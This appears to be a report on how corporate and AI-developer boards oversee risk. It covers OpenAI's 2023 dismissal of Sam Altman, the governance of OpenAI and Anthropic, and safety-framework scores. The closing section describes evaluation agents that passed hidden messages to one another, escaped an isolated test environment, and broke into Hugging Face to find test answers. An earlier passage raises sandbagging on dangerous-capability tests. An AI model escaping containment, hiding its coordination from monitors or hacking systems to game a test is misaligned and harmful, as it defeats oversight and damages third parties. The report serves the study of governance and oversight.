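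Much of the evidence in these three cases was ambiguous at the time. A bank that dismisses more than 1,000 people a year for misconduct might have a bad sales system, or it might be enforcing its rules well. Shareholders, subpostmasters and engineers who complain to a large company about its software are sometimes wrong. The fairest test is whether a director could have asked a better question with the information available that day. The Wells Fargo committee did fairly well on this test in May 2015, but Boeing's board did badly in November 2018 because the directors had not asked why a new plane had just crashed.

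Studying only disasters can also make a weak warning sign look reliable. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 boards get a briefing on a technical risk, and 50 of their companies are heading for disaster. Managers give a vague, reassuring briefing at 45 of those 50 companies, and also at 570 of the 950 that will be fine. Researchers who study only the 50 disasters will find vague reassurance in 90 per cent of them and may conclude that it is a reliable warning sign. But 570 of the 615 companies whose boards heard vague reassurance, or 93 per cent, had no disaster.

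Vague reassurance is still useful evidence for those boards, because about 7 per cent of the companies that gave it were heading for disaster, compared with about 1 per cent of the others. That would justify another question or an independent test, but not halting production at all 615 companies. Inquiries into disasters can't show how many companies gave vague reassurance and were safe, as 570 were here, because nobody holds a public inquiry into a board that believed its managers and was right. We also don't usually hear about boards that stopped a safe product because of a false alarm.

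A board could collect some of this missing evidence itself. Each year, it could randomly pick a few assurances it accepted two years earlier and pay someone independent of management to check whether they were true.

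## OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023

Unlike the boards of Boeing, Wells Fargo and the Post Office, which trusted their managers for too long, OpenAI's board stopped trusting its chief executive, Sam Altman. It dismissed him on 17 November 2023, about a year after the company released ChatGPT, and agreed to take him back four days later.

Much of the evidence about the dismissal comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Former directors and executives testified under oath, in depositions in 2025 or in court in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. They risked prosecution if they lied, but most had interests of their own. Two directors had lost their seats over the dismissal, and two executives had since founded rival AI companies. Lawyers also chose which parts of the depositions the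 jury saw.

### A board that answered to a mission

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023, two years before a restructuring, the nonprofit's board controlled the whole business. The directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that a nonprofit has no owners, that choosing and assessing the chief executive is one of its board's most important jobs, and that the board may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), but OpenAI didn't dispute that its board could dismiss the chief executive on those grounds.

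By November 2023, after several departures, the board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. These three needed a fourth vote for a majority, so they could dismiss Altman only if one of the executives joined them.

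### What directors say they were not told

Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, according to courtroom reporting by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. She wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but her account matches Toner's and McCauley's on this point.

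A board with a duty to humanity would want to know that OpenAI was about to offer its technology directly to the public, even though boards don't normally approve every product and OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview. Toner concluded from the episode that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

The second case involved GPT-4, a more powerful model that OpenAI had not yet released. In 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, made a version available in India through its search engine, Bing, before a safety review. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the court about this. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model presented a huge risk, but she thought the company needed to set strong precedents for when the technology became more powerful.

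Altman may not have been responsible for the India test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an investigation by *The New Yorker*, which found that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft had gone ahead anyway. The directors complained that Altman had not told them about it. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's own Deployment Safety Board, a group of staff who check models before release, or a joint board with Microsoft should have done the missing review.

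Directors say that on other occasions Altman told them something untrue. In the winter of 2022, he said the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

The board also found out late that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund that invested in young companies. D'Angelo heard other guests at a dinner question the fund's structure and emailed the board to ask about it. OpenAI had treated Altman as an independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in the company, so the directors thought he should have disclosed his ownership. Altman has said he did not benefit from the fund.

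### A dispute over who should join the board

In 2023 the directors tried to recruit an AI safety expert. The candidates included the researchers Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks, according to depositions reported in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). Toner testified that Altman had contributed significantly to a deadlock over the appointment and had generally proposed people with commercial start-up experience instead.

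There was a reasonable case for directors with business experience, since Sutskever later described the board as inexperienced "in board matters". A safety expert would have known what a proper review of GPT-4 involved, but would not have known about the India test unless someone told them.

Altman also suggested in April 2023 that D'Angelo leave the board, because Quora's chatbot product used models from OpenAI and its competitors. This was a conflict of interest, although Toner testified that it fell within limits the board had already agreed to. She thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active.

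### Fifty-two pages of screenshots

The outside directors had their own concerns but got much of their evidence from two executives. Sutskever told Toner about his worries in the autumn of 2023. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, spoke to the directors herself and supplied most of Sutskever's material.

After several conversations, the outside directors asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he had told them. He sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions with the directors "disappear".

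Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He was a source for the other directors, an executive with a grievance, and one of the four people who would vote on whether to remove Altman.

One allegation in the memo concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department did not think the model needed to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She checked with Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model was reviewed (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

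Murati had acted as a careful director would want, but the directors received her account through Sutskever, who had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the review had taken place. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released the model without a review. That assumption contradicts Murati's testimony, but it does not affect whether Altman misled her about the legal advice.

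Other allegations had even weaker support. Sutskever wrote that Altman had been pushed out of a previous job for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he never asked that executive about it. The memo suggested other people for the board to talk to, but Sutskever didn't recall the directors discussing this. Asked why he had not approached them himself, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He still thought secondhand knowledge could be useful, but called it "an invitation for further investigation".

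Investigating further was risky for the directors because many of the people who could confirm the allegations worked for Altman, and each extra interview made it more likely that he would hear of the plan and try to stop it. An outside law firm could have examined the documents first, but it would have needed access to company records and probably help from staff who reported to him.

### How the dismissal was decided and reversed

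On 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive. The next day the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned as president.

The board's brief explanation left employees to guess what Altman had done. The directors may have had good reasons for saying so little, since examples could have exposed Murati and Sutskever or invited a lawsuit. But the board was asking several hundred people to trust its decision to remove a popular chief executive.

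Murati did not help the board make its case. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her own conversations with the directors had mattered. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati thought the board had not followed a process people could trust, and she testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Yet she texted Altman that weekend that they had walked her through "all the reasons" he could not be chief executive.

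By Monday 20 November, the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming company Twitch. More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

Microsoft made the threat credible. Earlier that year it had agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, and it supplied the computing power OpenAI used to train its models. It announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff. During these talks, OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. Employees could therefore hope to follow Altman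 without losing the value of their shares, while those who stayed risked holding shares in a company with almost no staff.

Sutskever testified that the directors discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic that weekend, with Anthropic's leaders taking charge, but that the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He also recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI's destruction would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replying that it would be consistent.

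Toner's reply makes sense for a nonprofit. Directors with a duty to humanity might have to close a company that had become dangerous, even if investors lost everything. But closing OpenAI would not have stopped its work if most of the staff moved to Microsoft, where the board would have had no say. On 21 November the directors agreed to bring Altman back, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

### Altman's answer and the 2024 review

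Altman denied being dishonest, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Asked whether he always told the truth, he admitted that at times in his life he had not. He called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little justification (Quartz, 2026). He also said that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and stayed out of decisions where appropriate (Piedmont Exedra).

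The main evidence in Altman's favour is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board hired in December 2023. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. OpenAI published a summary of the review the following March. It said the firm had found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, and not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors and customers.

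WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticized the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, carrying out a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed in his deposition that the process was rushed.

McCauley's testimony does not necessarily contradict the finding on safety. She agreed with a lawyer that six incidents had contributed to the decision, and four of them involved safety: the deadlock over a safety expert, the three enhancements, the India test and GPT-4 Turbo. But a director can object to a false statement about a safety review without thinking that the model is dangerous. Murati, the source of the GPT-4 Turbo allegation, said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She wanted him to stay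 as chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

WilmerHale was probably right that the directors did not dismiss Altman over a dangerous product. But a board that cannot rely on what it hears about safety reviews has little basis for judging whether a product is dangerous, so the finding offers limited reassurance.

OpenAI has not published the full report, so outsiders can't compare the summary with the evidence. McCauley also questioned the independence of Bret Taylor, one of the two directors who oversaw the review, because Taylor had known Altman for a long time. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's independence. When the summary came out, Toner and McCauley replied that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI Has Full Confidence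 in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation*, 2024).

### What the trial decided

Musk lost because he had sued too late. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury decided unanimously in less than two hours, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the decision and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

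Even a ruling on that question might not have settled what happened between Altman and the board, because Musk's claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the directors' testimony was background to them. No court has ruled on whether Altman lied to the board.

### Three separate failures

OpenAI's directors had three problems, and solving one would not have solved the others. They were poorly informed, could not independently check what they heard, and lacked the support to make their decision last.

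The board's lack of information is its best-documented problem. Three directors gave similar accounts of ChatGPT's release, and none of the testimony described here contradicts them. Altman bears much of the responsibility, but the board had known since late 2022 that news was not reaching it. It could have given management a written list of events to report, such as new products and any use of a model before its safety review. But a list would not have protected the directors from a false report, like the one they say they received about the GPT-4 enhancements.

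The directors could not catch a false report without access to the safety board's records, or to staff who could speak without fear of Altman. They had screenshots from two executives instead. The allegations may all be true, but the directors had not tested them well enough to persuade a skeptic. For example, a director who had seen the GPT-4 Turbo review could have told employees exactly what Altman had said and why it was wrong.

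Better evidence might have kept Murati, and perhaps some of the staff, on the board's side, but it would not have changed the employees' financial interest in Altman's return or Microsoft's ability to hire them. Musk's lawyer used messages between Altman, Nadella and Taylor from that weekend to question whether the nonprofit's board could dismiss executives, according to *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. OpenAI insists that it can. The board did have that legal power in 2023, but the people who built the models and the company that paid for the computers could both leave, and the directors had not secured the support of either before they voted.

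## How the boards of frontier developers are set up to judge model risk

Since reinstating Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, OpenAI has reorganized around a safety committee that can halt a release. Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a trust that elects most of its directors.

### What these boards have to judge

Unlike bank directors, the directors of a frontier developer have to judge whether a model could help someone outside the company cause a disaster. They usually base that judgment on tests the company ran itself.

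These tests are hard to interpret. Suppose a new model fails all 50 tasks in a test of whether it could help plan a biological attack. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have used weaker prompts and tools than a determined attacker would. The model could also have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A director who sees only "0 of 50" can't tell which explanation is right. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, five of 12 developers scored zero for explaining how their testing methods match what real attackers could do.

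If the model has a dangerous ability, the directors have to judge the safeguards. Suppose the filters block 99.9 per cent of harmful requests, and 200 people each try 50 times. About ten requests will get through, and one may be enough to cause harm. None of the 12 developers had published a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed.

Some of the published danger thresholds are also difficult to apply. OpenAI had one for models that speed up AI research. A model would cross it if, for several months, it enabled advances as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. A director would have to judge whether an advance was that large, and specialists could disagree.

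A board that looks only at releases will also start too late. Employees can use a new model before customers do, and in that time someone could steal it or it could misbehave inside the company's systems. California's SB-53 therefore requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that internal use is also central to Anthropic's business. He reads the company's plan as "closing the loop", meaning having AI systems help build better ones.

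OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh harm to outsiders against shareholders' interests. But Delaware law gives outsiders no right to sue if directors get the balance wrong. Shareholders can sue, though the law protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes Anthropic's stock-market filing as giving it "wiggle room" in its commitment to humanity.

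### OpenAI: a committee that can halt a release

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company and owns 26 per cent of it. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the Foundation can appoint and remove all the company's directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

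The memorandum also lets the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Without that last provision, management could answer any objection by pointing out that the model had passed.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety framework, an internal group of staff assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the first decision on whether the model is safe enough to release. The SSC can intervene, but if it does nothing, the release goes ahead. If each release required the SSC's approval, a committee that had heard nothing would block the model by not voting.

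The committee's power to halt therefore depends on what its members are told and when. OpenAI's old board could not have used such a power to stop Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, because the directors learned about the test only afterwards.

Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, and Bret Taylor chairs both. Because they know the company's plans, these directors can raise a safety problem before the company has promised customers a product. But if the Foundation has to overrule the company, many of its directors will be overruling a board they sit on. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the settlement gave stronger protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

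Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the SSC and sits only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined him on that board and on the SSC. Christiano was one of the safety researchers the old directors had considered in 2023, before they deadlocked over adding an expert. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

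Christiano attends the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. This may be useful because he can hear management's presentations himself instead of relying on a colleague's summary. In explaining the appointment, the OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and said that its governance is stronger with people prepared to "challenge prevailing assumptions".

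He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. He will not work on any model evaluations there, or on anything related to OpenAI. This prevents a conflict of interest, but it also keeps one of the government's most experienced people from doing that work.

### Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to balance shareholders' interests against its public purpose at "key junctures" with consequences far beyond Anthropic. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes how the trust could at first elect a minority of the directors, and how the number it could elect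 rose over time.

The trust now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors through one of the company's five classes of share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out these classes. American companies file an S-1 before selling shares to the public.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
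| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors. The founders' candidates would win by 0.2 percentage points even if every Class A shareholder opposed them, so outside investors can't elect anyone without the founders' support. Anthropic kept these terms in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, days before the sale.

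Anthropic justifies the founders' share by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. If a board wants to delay a profitable model, founder control protects it from impatient shareholders. It offers much less protection if the founders are wrong about a model.

The trust's majority can also lapse. In early October 2026 the board had three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders and one seat that the trust had not filled since a resignation in May. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of the three directors elected by shareholders, so on most questions those three could have outvoted the trust's directors. These details come from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis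 of the charter on the forum LessWrong.

Executives also have a role in choosing directors. Amodei's sister Daniela is Anthropic's president and chairs the board. Because the trust controls most board seats, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trustees choose their own successors but must tell the committee in advance. This lets her comment on who will choose the directors who oversee her, though it doesn't give her a veto.

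### How others can overrule the trust

Before the company went public, loops found nothing in its charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. Loops guessed that the trust agreement, then unpublished, let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

Anthropic has since published the agreement and created the Class E shares, which give employees votes on certain matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. One argument for this is that four or five trustees who choose their own successors could make a serious mistake, and somebody should be able to correct it. But the founders and employees own a lot of Anthropic stock, so they may lose money when the trust blocks a release. At OpenAI in 2023, employees with valuable shares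 helped reverse the board's decision within days.

If Anthropic or its directors ignored the trust agreement, few shareholders could sue to enforce it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that a shareholder or group would need to hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes continuously for a year and throughout the lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in October, that would require roughly $100 billion of stock, after excluding the 28 per cent that Amazon and Google own without general votes. By contrast, Delaware law lets a shareholder with $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue over how its directors balanced their duties. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the trust agreement, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on outside shareholders.

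Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, their control will end and the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Both a hostile buyer and shareholders who thought the board was neglecting safety would then need longer to replace the elected directors.

### Who decides on a release at Anthropic

Before each release, a team at Anthropic tests whether the model could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to release the model, delay it, restrict access or withhold it from general use. It also writes Risk Reports under its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. However, according to Sharma, both the board and the trust must approve the report if the case for going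 ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create.

That argument deserves the extra check. Suppose five developers each create a 1 per cent annual chance of a disaster. Each can truthfully say that it adds little to the roughly 4 per cent chance the others create, but together the five create a chance of nearly 5 per cent. If all five relax their safeguards for this reason, the total rises and the argument becomes easier to make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found clauses in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 frameworks that allowed this kind of reasoning, and warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

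For other releases, the two executives make the final decision under the policy. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule in the prospectus leaving such decisions to the board. A board can still overrule a chief executive, since it can dismiss him. The trust's usual route is slower, because it would have to replace directors, who would then have to overrule or replace the chief executive, and a release could easily happen before they did.

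The charter in force before the sale required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can also stop company decisions. The clearest example is the Risk Reports that need the trust's approval.

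Delay would also be expensive. Anthropic has about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year after September 2026, according to Zinner. Several of its suppliers own shares without general votes, so they can't vote out a cautious board, but their contracts cover what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay.

### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Founders also dominate the votes at three other large developers. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, through shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chair, has a majority through similar shares. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which took over his AI company xAI in 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's arrangement with theirs. But Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no equivalent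 of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Foundation, so Zuckerberg could vote a director off Meta's board for opposing a release he wanted.

In their annual filings, Alphabet and Meta treat AI mainly as another business risk, like competition, privacy and regulation. Alphabet's audit and compliance committee oversees most of the company's major risks. Meta's audit and risk oversight committee has a similar role, which includes overseeing how people can use Meta's services to cause harm. Either committee could ask for the results of dangerous-capability tests, but it would have to find time for them alongside the accounts and the company's legal problems. SpaceX's directors have to oversee rockets and satellites as well as AI.

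### Scores for 12 safety frameworks

The most systematic comparison of developers' governance is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion was scored from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (the highest possible standard). The criteria covered how developers identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they govern that work, with the four areas weighted equally. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

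Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and the median was 18. These scores are low, but the standard was deliberately demanding. A developer that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90 per cent on board oversight, Anthropic scored 25 per cent, and the other nine companies scored 10 per cent or less. The results for governance as a whole were quite different.

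| Developer | Board oversight | Governance as a whole | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 35% | 33% |
| Naver | 90% | 18% | 10% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 16% | 16% |

Naver's framework describes board oversight well but scores badly on almost everything else. Anthropic led on governance partly because it described in detail an executive responsible for risk. It scored 75 per cent on that criterion, where the median was zero.

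The researchers scored companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a careful company would score badly if its document was vague. A company could also score well while breaking its promises. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The researchers also checked whether a framework described a process but did not assess how good the process was. They disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

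Some of the scores are out of date. The researchers assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Its board now has a safety and risk committee, and the current policy requires the board and the trust to approve some Risk Reports. Anthropic might therefore score higher on board oversight in a new assessment, although SaferAI's method gives no credit for a committee that appears only in a stock-market filing. For the same reason, OpenAI would get no credit for the SSC's powers under the California memorandum unless its framework also described them.

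### Directors' backgrounds and the judgments they face

Kolter and Christiano can read a technical test report and ask follow-up questions about it. If management told them that a model had failed every dangerous task, they would know to ask how hard the testers had tried to get it to succeed.

Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two members in October 2026, and neither was an AI researcher. Vas Narasimhan is chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell is a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience is relevant because drug companies regularly decide whether test results justify selling a product that could hurt people. But drug trials follow established methods, and a regulator reviews the results before the drug goes on sale. Drugs also mainly harm the people who take them, while a dangerous model could harm people who have never used it.

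Of the directors named in October, Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, probably had the most experience of AI research. If a test result is ambiguous, the other directors will naturally turn to him, but he is also one of the two executives who decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Even if he explains the result honestly, the board would be learning how to judge a decision from someone who helped make it, much as nonexpert boards learned from their CISOs what good cybersecurity looked like.

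The trust could provide some of the missing expertise. Anthropic says the trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and in October 2026 the trust added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

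General experience may be enough for the trust's main job of choosing directors. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped select the first trustees. But the trust must also approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with other developers. The trustees need to know what competitors' models can do, and whether Anthropic's would add as little danger as management believes, to judge such a report.

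Before the financial crisis, bank boards with more financial experts approved more dangerous strategies. That is less of a risk with OpenAI's choice of experts, because the bank directors were experts in how banks make money, whereas Christiano has spent most of his career on how AI systems could go wrong. He could still be mistaken about a particular model, and he worked at OpenAI for years, so he may share some of its researchers' assumptions. Anthropic's committee members are less likely to share its researchers' assumptions but also less able to spot them.

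## How OpenAI's safety committee fared in 2026

On 12 May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit about how the committee had used its power over releases. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He added that the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quoted the testimony in a September report.

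Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than listen to briefings, although he was describing his own committee's work. The requests for information may be more useful than the formal delays, because they can hold up a release without forcing the committee to confront the chief executive. But outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or how many it let through without delay. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for short delays they could easily accept.

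Much of the committee's known work concerns releases. When OpenAI made the committee independent, it said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI had a serious safety failure with a model it never planned to release.

### A break-in during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other organizations, during a test of how well they could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in an environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet, and it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Many copies of the models worked on the test as separate agents. They found a way to leave one another messages in a service that supplied them with software, and used flaws in that service to reach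 the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face because they expected to find answers to the test there.

A research prototype carried out most of the attack, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's report and an independent investigation.

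OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that includes a detailed timeline. The dates in the critics' report match it.

| Date in 2026 | What the models did | What people at OpenAI noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents | Nothing known |
| Late May | Reached the internet | An internal team saw some of the messages and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the software service | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that stopping the test was not required |
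| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing known |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a breach, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | Staff investigated an alert, linked the models to Hugging Face and told the public |

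OpenAI's staff therefore noticed part of the problem three times before the break-in. OpenAI has not explained what the team that saw the messages in May did about them. On 27 June the on-call staff worked out that agents were using the service both as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board on 5 July. The information had not reached the responders' own leaders, who were well below the board of directors.

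The early signs were probably harder to read at the time than they are now, because on-call staff could easily have taken strange network activity during a test of hacking ability for a model doing its job. By 5 July that explanation was much weaker, because responders knew that agents had taken over one of OpenAI's own systems. Staff blocked the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents got out again the next day and later used further flaws that neither OpenAI nor the service's maker had known about. The repairs would have been a sensible response to a faulty service, but OpenAI also had models searching for flaws.

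Not For Private Gain concludes that the evidence strongly suggests the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. OpenAI partly agrees. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), used "should" instead of "could".

OpenAI detected the break-in at Hugging Face indirectly, while investigating a 19 July alert about the agents' separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. Staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had stolen some of them. By then Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion.

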